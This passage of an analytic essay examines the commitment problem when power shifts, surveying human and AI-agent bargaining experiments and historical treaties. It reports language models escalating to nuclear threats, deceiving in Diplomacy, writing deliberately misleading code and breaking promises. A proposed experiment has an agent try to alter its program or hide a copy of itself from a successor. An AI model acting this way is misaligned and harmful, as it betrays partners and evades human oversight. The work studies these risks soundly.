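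Still, people responded to the incentives much more gradually than the theory predicts. Lowering the declining player's initial chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the value of a fight to that player from 11 tokens to 9. In theory, players should always fight at 0.8 and never at 0.7, but fights fell by only about 16 percentage points. This was partly because rising players offered fewer than 9 tokens in about half of the games at 0.7. Declining players also turned down a quarter of the offers of all 10 tokens.

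People kept the peace surprisingly often in the baseline. A fight there brings the declining player a net gain of 15 tokens four times in five and a loss of 5 otherwise, so a cautious person might well prefer a certain 10. Ten tokens is also half of the total, which many people would consider fair. But fairness mattered little when fighting cost only 1 token. A fight was then worth 15 tokens on average to the declining player, and an equal split no longer made peace significantly more likely.

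When a fight cost 9 tokens, people almost never fought in the later games. This fits Powell's condition, but the condition predicts human behaviour only roughly, since people fight about half the time close to the threshold on either side.

### A longer future can make things worse

People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but when power shifts permanently, a longer future should lead to more fights. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this with 72 students. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the others. The rising player's chance of winning a fight was 0.3 in round 1 and 0.7 from then on. A fight cost each player a fifth of one round's prize, and the winner took the whole prize in every remaining round.

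Declining players should reject every first offer in the longer game, but accept any offer of at least 0.73 of the prize in the shorter one. Each student played against a full set of opponents twice. The first time, rejection rates were 54 percent in the longer game and 55 percent in the shorter one. The second time, they were 63 and 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for generous offers of 0.7 or more. With experience, declining players rejected 61 percent of these in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one.

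Fights in the shorter game were far more common than predicted, partly because rising players offered too little. Their average offer was 0.56 at first and 0.63 the second time. An independent experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, which Tingley mentions, used a different model and also found more conflict when the future was longer.

This seems to contradict the result that students in Nanjing fought less when they kept the same partner, but the shift in power in Tingley's game was permanent, as it is for A and B. The odds in Nanjing reset at the start of each game, so the rising player soon needed the other's goodwill again.

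### Binding promises and side payments

In one version of Abbink and colleagues' experiment, the rising player chose the offers for both rounds at the start, and a computer carried them out. This is the closest test of a promise that the rising agent can't take back. Offering 11 tokens in total should be enough for peace, and would leave the rising player with 9 tokens instead of an expected loss of 1 from a fight.

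Binding promises reduced the rate of fighting only from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. Rising players offered fewer than 11 tokens in 42.2 percent of games, and declining players fought after about 60 percent of those offers. Declining players also fought after 31.8 percent of the offers that should have satisfied them.

In theory, a rising agent should be willing to pay for the ability to make binding promises. The rising players in this experiment would have gained nothing, on average, by doing so. They earned an average of 3.6 tokens with binding promises and 3.7 without, because some offered too little and ended up in fights while others offered more than they needed. Binding promises raised the declining players' average from 10.2 to 11.8.

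People refused side payments at a similar rate in a game without a shift in power. In *Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), one player could offer the other money to avoid a contest. Binding offers reduced conflict, but 30 percent of the people who received one rejected it. According to Abbink and colleagues, non-binding offers did not reduce conflict in that experiment.

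These refusals matter for the fixes that depend on a narrow margin. In the two-round example, the original deal gives A 1.6, compared with the 1.5 it expects from fighting. If A behaved like these students, B would be wise to offer more than 1.6, even with perfect enforcement.

In *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, people who were about to receive an offer could first commit to rejecting proposals, which should force the other side to concede more. They took advantage of this less than theory predicts, so a race to commit to extreme demands may be less severe among people than among agents that calculate every advantage.

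None of these experiments let the players bargain over power itself, as players do in Chadefaux's model. Tingley suggested such a test in 2011. Dong and Huang's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close, with six versions and 60 subjects planned for each. In most versions, the declining player can accept the first offer and pay 2 points to improve its odds in round 2. The payment represents economic sanctions that weaken the rising side.

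In one version, the players compete for 50 points, and each loses 15 if they fight. The declining player's chance of winning starts at 0.6 and would normally fall to 0.3, but paying 2 points for sanctions raises it to 0.7. A later fight would then be worth 0.7 × 50 − 15 = 20 points to the declining player, or 18 after the payment. The rising player should therefore offer 18 points to prevent the sanctions, compared with 15 if sanctions were not an option.

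In another version, the total is 40 points, a fight costs 9, and paying only keeps the declining player's chance of winning at 0.6. Fighting immediately is then worth 15 points, while paying and fighting later is worth 13, as is the first prize. Dong and Huang therefore predict a preventive fight. The design tests whether limiting a shift in power can bring peace, but the declining player decides whether to limit it. Chadefaux's proposal requires the rising player to give up power voluntarily, which may be harder.

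### Agreements that nothing enforces

Letting players talk worked better than the theory predicts. In the Nanjing version with messages, players could write to each other freely for two minutes before each game. Declining players fought in only 28.9 percent of games, although nothing they agreed on was binding. Rising players earned 6.4 tokens on average, up from 3.7 without messages, and declining players did no worse.

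The messages seem to have helped players settle on an equal split of the total, either as 10 tokens and then nothing or as 5 in each round. The second split is more surprising, because a declining player who accepts 5 tokens has to trust the rising player to give them the other 5 later. Without messages, declining players fought after 66.1 percent of offers of 5 tokens, compared with 31.2 percent with messages.

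In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would honour a coin toss, much like the lottery that Powell proposed for indivisible prizes. They put 198 students into fixed pairs, which competed 30 times for a prize worth a dollar. A coin toss gave the prize to one player, but if either player rejected the result, both would spend money on a contest in which a player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In theory, each player spends 25 cents on the contest and expects a net gain of 25 cents, so the loser of the toss should always reject it.

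Losers accepted the result 58 percent of the time when the toss was automatic. They accepted it 61 percent of the time when the toss took place only if both players asked for it, and 78 percent when each player also had to pay 5 cents. But both players asked for the toss only 26 percent of the time when there was a fee, compared with 71 percent when it was free. Overall, pairs avoided conflict 54 percent of the time with the automatic toss, 41 percent with the free optional one and 20 percent with the fee.

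Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee worked mainly as a signal, because people who paid it usually intended to accept the result. A player who paid and then rejected a bad result could not fool the same partner for long. The loser of one toss also had a good chance of winning the next, which was a reason to keep the arrangement going. People share for the same reason in Kocherlakota's model, but a lasting shift in power removes that reason. The experiment is therefore more encouraging about unenforced lotteries between equals than about B's promises in round 2.

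### Growing and shrinking prizes

Expectations about the prize can matter as well as expectations about power. In *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), pairs played 21 rounds, during which one player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. If neither player challenged the other, they divided the round's prize equally. A challenge destroyed part of the prize and divided the rest according to strength. The prize stayed constant for some pairs, grew for others and shrank for the rest.

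Whether the prize grows, shrinks or stays constant, the theory predicts that the declining player will challenge in the first eight rounds and the rising player in the last eight, with peace in between. In practice, conflict was most common when the prize was shrinking and least common when it was growing. It was significantly less common than predicted only when the prize was growing. When the prize was constant or shrinking, rising players challenged more often than predicted.

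Jiang and colleagues explain this with a model in which people dislike starting fights and respond to how others treat them. Their game doesn't test the commitment problem, because a challenge affects only the current round's prize and an early attack cannot stop the other player from gaining power. But the game suggests that two parties whose joint gains are growing may stay at peace more easily than the standard model implies.

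### From students to AI agents

These experiments are good evidence that the commitment problem changes what people do, but weaker evidence about how often it would cause a serious conflict, partly because the stakes were small. The students in Nanjing earned about $10 on average for an hour's session. In the baseline game, the expected gain from fighting instead of accepting all 10 tokens was about 3 US cents, so taking a fair split or punishing a stingy offer cost almost nothing. Larger stakes might bring behaviour closer to the theory, with more fights in some versions and fewer in others.

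Nearly all the subjects were students, and experienced negotiators might act differently. Tingley ran the longer game with a separate group, some of whom played it after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If better strategic reasoning does make people follow the model more closely, skilled AI agents might fight more often than these students when the model predicts a fight.

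Enforcement was also guaranteed in the experiments. When a rising player made a binding promise, the experimenters' computer carried it out, and no player could bribe, overpower or deceive the computer. The results therefore show how people respond to a promise that is sure to be kept, but A and B's difficulty is finding a way to guarantee one. The players also could not let a partner read the rules they would use to decide in round 2, or hand both sides' decisions to a successor they had built together.

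## Experiments with AI agents

Students who bargained under shifting power followed the theory only roughly. AI agents might calculate more exactly, or they might reproduce the human habits in their training text. Recent experiments give some evidence on whether AI agents have the commitment problem and whether the proposed fixes help.

### Rising and declining powers in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

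Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Two of the seven scenarios described a rising power challenging a declining one. In every game that used these scenarios, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. For example, Claude, leading a declining power, wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further".

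Time limits seem to have mattered more than decline. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games in the rising-and-declining scenarios, which had no deadline, and its most extreme actions in them ranged from moving nuclear weapons forward to a single limited strike. In a standoff with a 12-turn deadline, it threatened to destroy cities and won both games. Across all scenarios, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. Claude usually escalated to threatening cities with or without a deadline.

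### How much the prompts supplied

The prompts probably supplied much of the preventive reasoning. Payne told the declining power that it was declining and that looking weak would speed its decline, and told the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order. Claude cited the prompt as its reason for attacking, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

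The evidence is weaker still because Claude was leading the rising power when it wrote this. In the bargaining model, the declining agent has reason to hurry, and the rising agent does better to wait. A language model that expresses urgency in both roles may be repeating familiar language about great powers instead of working out who gains from delay.

The decline was also only described in the prompt. Combat changed the countries' forces, but neither country grew stronger with time, so a model that waited would not have faced the stronger rival that the prompt led it to expect. A better test would change the real odds and leave out the words "rising" and "declining". Payne had the models play both countries, and their styles persisted, but this does not separate the effect of real decline from the effect of being told about it.

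The game also offered no bargain that could fail, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss and the models could not make enforceable agreements. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The experiment therefore shows that language models readily produce arguments for preventive conflict, but not that they would reject a good bargain because they distrust a rising partner.

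### Agents that foresee a worse bargain

A business game gives better evidence of that distrust. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, studied a seller that can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the product is worthless to anyone else. Once the seller has paid, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller still does better to accept than to refuse. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

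Much like A, the seller would gain from a deal, but its bargaining power collapses before the other side has to pay. An option contract that lets the buyer purchase the product for $15,000 could fix this. If this is the only way to buy, the buyer will pay for an adapted product, and the seller makes $7,000. If the buyer can ignore the option and make a new offer, the seller is no better protected than before.

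Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play both roles and compared the results with Hoppe and Schmitz's earlier experiment on people. The table shows how often the two sides took part and the seller adapted the product.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Automatic sale at a fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option that the buyer can renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |
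| Option that nobody can renegotiate | 90.9% | 100% |

A contract that the buyer could reopen still encouraged people to invest, perhaps because both sides felt that the seller deserved the agreed price. The same contract had no effect on the AI agents. One Claude seller explained that the buyer would decline the option and offer about zero, "which I would accept".

The fixed price failed for a different reason. It guaranteed payment whether or not the seller adapted the product, so the seller had no reason to adapt it. The AI buyers foresaw this and refused to sign. A binding promise from B could fail in the same way if it removed A's reason to do its part.

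To test whether the agents had just recognised a textbook problem, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting was unprofitable even when nobody could renegotiate the option. Only one of the 185 sellers that reached the decision adapted. In another version, the seller named the final price, and every seller adapted without a contract. The agents were therefore responding to who would hold the bargaining power later, which A also has to consider.

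Removing the instruction to maximise profit made almost no difference. Across all versions where the buyer could set the final price, or where a named price was not binding, only two of 5,194 sellers adapted. This is strong evidence that current AI agents can foresee that a bargain will be broken and refuse to rely on it. It also suggests that they would respond much more sharply to small changes in the terms than the students in Nanjing did.

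However, the sellers could avoid becoming weak by not investing, whereas A declines whatever it does. The sellers also had no way to attack. And the agents could not exchange free-form messages, though exchanging them had reduced fighting considerably among people.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

The researchers wrote the contracts in the option game, but Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate their own in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players crossed a small board of coloured squares, and each move used up a chip of the matching colour. Each player had chips of mostly one colour, so they often needed each other's help to finish.

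Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. Players failed to honour 32 percent of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate varied from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B. The reliability of an AI agent's promise may therefore depend heavily on the model behind it, and a partner that can't identify the model has little basis for judging the promise.

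Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree in advance on which squares each would pay for. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into a short program that made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay lost its entire score, so the score served as a kind of bond. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the other model decided at each move whether the agreement applied.

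On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a contract written as a program, and 46 percent with one written in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

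On boards where one player could finish alone, programmed contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. This is a problem for any fix that needs the stronger side's consent. In the two-round example, B accepts a binding deal in round 1 to avoid a fight, but a player that can safely refuse doesn't have that reason to accept.

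The players could also negotiate side payments from the points they earned by finishing. On the unequal boards, these deals were often lopsided, and in 39 percent of cases only one player received anything. Take-it-or-leave-it demands gained the stronger player an average of 7.4 points net. Enforcement made the payments reliable, but the terms still depended on who was stronger when the players negotiated.

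### Side payments and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of getting six language models to cooperate. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to cheat. On a scale where 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any of these methods.

In the contract version, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if all the players accepted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract might require a player who defects alone to pay 2 to the other. The defector then ends up with 1 instead of 3 and the other player with 2 instead of 0, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Contracts like this raised the average score to 0.80.

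Contracts had their weakest results in a game that resembles A and B's bargain. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns or keep them. Most models wrote a contract that made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 percent of the time, and they agreed on a contract less often than in the other games. This suggests that language models have more trouble designing a deal when the players have different roles and temptations.

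Tewolde and colleagues also tested mediators, which are the closest of these devices to a merged successor. Each model proposed a plan for a neutral third party that would act for any player who handed over its decision. All players could read the winning plan before choosing whether to take part. Mediators raised the average score to 0.70, though the older model GPT-4o often failed to use them.

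Playing repeatedly with the same partner gave an average of 0.59. Letting players see a new partner's record gave only 0.23 or 0.32, depending on how much of the record they saw. In simulations where the more successful models became more common, repetition, mediators and contracts all reached about 1.0. These results favour contracts and mediators over reputation, but the experiments did not allow players to escape a contract or take back a decision they had delegated. A mediator acts only once and has no goals of its own, so creating one avoids the hardest parts of building a successor.

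Earlier experiments gave AI agents much less freedom to design their agreements. Wyse and colleagues describe work on learning agents that bargained over a single number in an otherwise fixed contract. Language models had already negotiated skillfully, but also tended to deceive, in Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances and can betray them.

### Deposits

Experiments with deposits are rarer. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes an online market in which AI sellers can claim that their goods are high quality and back the claim with a deposit held in escrow. Sellers with only their reputations to protect offered fewer high-quality goods towards the end of the game, but the number stayed steady when they could also post deposits.

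This fits the theory of paying in stages, since a deposit is still at risk on the last sale. But deposits can also leave sellers with less money for production. In the paper's model, sellers who back their goods earn 16 per round if the money for deposits is separate from their production budget, compared with 9 in a market of low-quality goods. If both come out of the same budget, most of that advantage disappears. An AI agent that had to lock up computing power as a bond might face a similar loss.

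The escrow settles each sale within a single round, so the seller has no time to become so powerful that losing its deposit would no longer deter it. The experiment also doesn't model the risk that a powerful agent could bribe or overpower whoever holds the money.

### Programs that read each other

To make commitments through source code, agents must be able to understand one another's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and renamed the programs, and 84 percent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

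Whether this is accurate enough for A depends on how common honest programs are. A can accept the original deal if the risk of a breach is at most 20 percent. Suppose A judges honest and dishonest programs with 88 percent accuracy. If half of all programs are honest, a program that passes A's check has a 12 percent chance of being dishonest, and A can accept. If only a fifth are honest, the chance is about 35 percent, and A should attack. The real risk could be higher, because the people who wrote the test programs were not trying to fool a reader.

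Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and others only to earn as much as possible. In each of ten stages, a copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The new programs could also read each other while they played.

The researchers measured cooperation mainly through payoffs and used GPT-4o to look for deceptive features in the code. Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote code to mislead a reader, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost only moderately to exploitation.

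The two games had different long-run results in simulations where successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their payoffs replaced both other types. Readable code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, as Duclaux and colleagues also found.

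The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier stages. Relying on the past is sensible when a game keeps repeating, but it would be dangerous for A, because B's incentives change in round 2. The agents also wrote a new program for every stage, so a promise in one program did not bind the next.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, developed a more systematic way to write such programs. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the payoffs it earned and tests of whether it runs properly. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. These tasks mainly required agents to match their actions, so the results provide little evidence about whether a program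 would keep a promise that its owner had come to regret.

In both experiments, the program made all the moves, so neither tested whether a language model would act outside a program it had published.

### An experiment with a real shift in power

There appears to be no published experiment in which any of the four fixes is available and one AI agent becomes more capable between signing a deal and carrying it out. The hold-up game comes closest, but it changes only the seller's bargaining position, not either agent's capability.

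An experiment using the two-round example could fill this gap. If each prize is worth 100 points and everything else is scaled to match, attacking in round 1 is worth 150 points to A and 30 to B. The experimenters could compare the versions in this table.

| Version | A's total if it keeps the peace | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's chance stays at 80 percent, and A gets 80 points from each prize | 160 | Peace |
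| A's chance falls, with no fix | At most 130 | A attacks |
| A takes the first prize, then a 20 percent indexed share | 120 | A attacks |
| B gives up enough power to leave A a 70 percent chance | At least 160 | Peace |
| B posts a bond worth 35 points and promises A 60 of the second prize | 160 | Peace |
| B makes the same promise in a program that it cannot change | 160 | Peace |
| B makes the same promise in a program that it can secretly replace | At most 130 | A attacks |
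| Both hand everything to a successor that gives A's goals 80 percent | 160 | Peace |

In the version where B gives up power, A also takes the whole first prize. The indexed share is worth including because its formula looks fair, so if A accepted it, A would probably be following a social norm instead of calculating its payoff. The version without a shift in power serves as a control, because an agent that attacked there would be aggressive for some reason other than the shift.

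The instructions should give the odds without calling either side rising or declining, and each model should play both roles. The experimenters should also vary the numbers and the story. Repeating the same game would add little, since Yao and colleagues' agents made the same decision almost every time. If A always attacks in round 1, the experimenters won't see what B would have done later, so they should also ask B to play round 2 as if A had waited.

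Stated odds would test only whether the agents understand the incentives. In a second stage, the fight could be a real contest, such as a programming task, and B could receive more computing power or a stronger model before round 2. Trial contests beforehand would show how large an upgrade would give B an 80 percent chance of winning. B could then, in a closed test environment, look for ways to recover its bond, alter its program or keep a hidden copy out of the successor. A fix that worked in the first stage but failed here would have depended on the experimenters' perfect enforcement.

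## Historical cases: treaties, shared institutions and company deals

States and companies have had to strike bargains under shifting power without an experimenter to guarantee that promises hold, and with far more at stake than participants in an experiment. Their deals include rough versions of every fix except readable source code. It is usually harder to tell whether the deal or something else kept the peace.

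### Intelsat

Intelsat, which had 19 member countries in 1964, owned the first global system of communications satellites. The American member, a private company called Comsat, held more than half of the ownership and votes and managed the system. As other countries sent more traffic, members' ownership shares matched their use of the system less closely. A paper for the conference that negotiated Intelsat's permanent rules, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), argued that resetting the shares at regular intervals would stop the gap from growing.

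Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in 1973. Under the operating agreement, which the Republic of Cyprus printed in *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998), each member's investment share equalled its percentage of all use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months, and reset the shares every 1 March. No share could fall below 0.05 percent. A member's share determined how much capital it had to contribute, how much it got back and how many votes it had on the board. By the late 1990s, Comsat's share had fallen to about a fifth.

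At each reset, members whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen. The payments were based on the original cost of Intelsat's assets minus depreciation and debts. If the system was worth $400 million by this measure and a member's share fell from 50 to 40 percent, it received $40 million. Pure indexing in the two-round example has no such payment. Adding one would not save the deal, because B would owe the money in round 2, when it would be strong enough to refuse.

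The index was also hard to inflate, because a member had to buy more satellite service to get a larger share. By contrast, oil producers whose quotas depend on their production capacity can seek larger quotas just by overstating that capacity.

Commercial power was shifting slowly, and a member could do little harm by leaving. The treaty required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival international system, and for years most of them depended on American rockets to launch satellites. These limits may have held the group together as much as the formula did. Intelsat also controlled a service that everyone wanted, and its board could impose sanctions on members that fell three months behind on their charges. After the United States approved private competitors in the 1980s, members had less reason to keep the arrangement, and in 2001 they turned Intelsat into a private company.

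Intelsat is therefore good evidence that an indexed share can last for decades when the parties need a common service, but we can infer little from it about A and B because no member could have taken the satellites by force.

### The OpenAI-Microsoft clause

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to its technology. The licence was to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared that it had achieved AGI.

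Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was an indexed share with a single step. Microsoft would keep its rights as OpenAI's technology improved, then lose them once the technology passed a set threshold. OpenAI, the rising party, would decide when that had happened.

OpenAI also had a strong reason to declare AGI early. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put its payments to Microsoft at about 20 percent of its revenue, and most of those payments would have stopped after a declaration. OpenAI earned more than $20 billion in 2025, so the payments would have come to over $4 billion a year. The two chief executives also disagreed on what would count as AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in late 2025 that "we built AGI", while Satya Nadella of Microsoft had proposed 10 percent growth in the world economy as the real test.

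Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters. Vague terms in one of these bonds led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds use triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place, but there is no comparable measurement for AGI.

The companies revised the clause several times. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording, including a profit test that journalists found in a 2023 agreement. The terms in the last two rows of the table come from announcements by Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

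| Date | How the companies would establish AGI | What Microsoft would have afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI's board declares it | No access to later models |
| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | No access to later models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Rights to models and products through 2032, but no further revenue share |
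| April 2026 | They no longer need to | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 and a capped revenue share through 2030 |

Microsoft gained protection in the 2025 revision even though OpenAI had become much stronger. Its leverage dated from 2019, when OpenAI badly needed money. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the investors' contributions, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. To secure new financing, OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025, and it needed Microsoft's approval to do so. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. This supports Mohseni's advice that a declining party should settle terms while it still has bargaining power, provided someone will enforce them later.

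In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the index and chose fixed dates, having already tried a definition of AGI, a profit figure and a panel of experts. Payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads as the end of the AGI condition. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to worry about a declaration of AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI still have a lot to lose from a break. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so it gains when OpenAI grows. A has no such stake in B, and if it did, it would need a court to protect that stake. Courts could enforce every version of the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI,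 and the worst outcome either company faced was an expensive lawsuit.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty is one of the clearest cases of a rising power agreeing to limit its own strength. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had a bigger economy and had announced plans for a fleet "second to none". Japan was also building quickly. In February 1922, these three countries, France and Italy signed the treaty, which limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers.

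| Country | Limit in tons |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The signatories also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Chadefaux, who proved that states need not fight if they can bargain over power itself, counts 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships that the United States had to destroy. Scrapping them wasted a lot of steel, but Britain could easily confirm that they were gone.

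Power was clearly shifting between Britain and the United States, but it is less clear that they would have fought. Chadefaux quotes a 1919 letter to President Wilson from his adviser Edward House, who compared relations with Britain to those between England and Germany before the war. He also quotes a British official who wrote in 1927, five years after the treaty, that war with America was "not 'unthinkable'". By then the rivalry had moved to cruisers, whose size the treaty limited but whose numbers it did not. If the two countries stayed at peace while suspicion and competition continued, the limits on battleships can't fully explain the peace. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, and neither country's voters wanted to pay for a naval race.

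Japan, the harder test, had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and received 60. This was arguably a good deal, because American shipyards could have far outbuilt Japan's in an open race. The treaty also barred the United States and Britain from fortifying new bases across much of the western Pacific. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and their influence grew. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then built the battleship *Yamato* and kept its size secret. At about 64,000 tons, it was nearly twice the old limit.

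In 1940, Congress approved expanding the American fleet by about 70 percent. Japan could expect to fall further behind each year, and it attacked in December 1941. This sequence fits Quek's finding that the commitment problem shaped Japan's decisions. But Japan was also fighting in China and had just lost its supply of American oil, so the end of the treaty was at most one of several causes.

The treaty had no inspectors or penalties. It relied on foreign observers, who would probably notice a battleship during the years it took to build in a large shipyard. Compliance was weaker where cheating was harder to see, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but a copy of a trained model is easier to hide than either.

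The treaty also froze a ratio without changing the industrial capacity or political aims behind it, so a limit that suited both sides when they signed it might not suit them twelve years later. The United States kept its factories and could rebuild faster than anyone else, while Japan's later governments no longer wanted what their predecessors had accepted.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

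After 1945, Germany's industry was likely to recover and outgrow France's. The Treaty of Versailles had imposed limits on Germany after the previous war, but they had collapsed. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between them "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to do this in April 1951.

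Germany could keep growing under this arrangement, but it could not easily turn that growth into weapons unnoticed. A body called the High Authority monitored the two industries and could fine those who broke the rules. Chadefaux points out that it could not physically force anyone to obey. He thinks monitoring was still useful because it gave early warning and because the rules were precise enough that a lasting breach would have to be deliberate.

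In the two-round example, this kind of warning helps A only if it arrives while A can still fight effectively. France could rely on more than its own army, because American and British troops were also stationed in West Germany, alongside French ones. West Germany had no army until 1955 and then built one inside NATO, the American-led military alliance. The Soviet Union was also a common enemy of all six members. West Germany was in no position to attack France in 1951, with or without the Community, so the first years of peace provide very little evidence about pooled control.

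When cheap oil and imports left Europe with too much coal, the High Authority asked in 1959 for emergency powers over production and trade. The member governments refused and mostly dealt with the problem themselves. They had pooled control on the understanding that doing so would not hurt them much, and they took some control back when the arrangement became painful.

Coal and steel became less important to military power as oil and nuclear weapons took their place. The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002, after fifty years, and its members remained at peace, so control over the two materials was probably no longer what prevented a war. The Community may have mattered more as the first step towards wider European institutions, which gave each member more to lose from a conflict. Its founders wanted a protected market as well as security, which makes it hard to isolate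 the effect of shifting power.

### The union of England and Scotland

States have occasionally gone further and merged. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. Both parliaments voted to merge into a single one from 1 May 1707. Scotland was the declining side, since its attempt to found a colony in Panama had failed disastrously and England was growing richer. The Scots' one strong remaining threat was to choose a different monarch, perhaps one friendly to France.

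The negotiators of the 1707 union between England and Scotland had to agree on how much weight each side would get, much as the makers of a merged successor would. Scotland had about a sixth of the joint population and was to pay just over 2 percent of the land tax. It received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 percent. England also paid Scotland nearly £400,000, partly to compensate it for taking on a share of English debt. This gave Scotland a benefit up front, since most of the trade benefits it hoped for would take years to arrive.

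The union of England and Scotland was voluntary only in a loose sense. In 1705 the English Parliament threatened to block Scotland's main exports and treat Scots as foreigners unless Scotland agreed to negotiate. Some Scottish politicians who supported the union received English money.

The treaty promised to preserve Scotland's church and legal system, but no outside body could enforce that promise. The new parliament, in which English members had an overwhelming majority, interpreted the treaty itself. In 1712 parliament gave landowners back the right to choose ministers in the Scottish church, which many Scots considered a breach. A tax on malt the next year caused such anger that a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union failed by only four votes.

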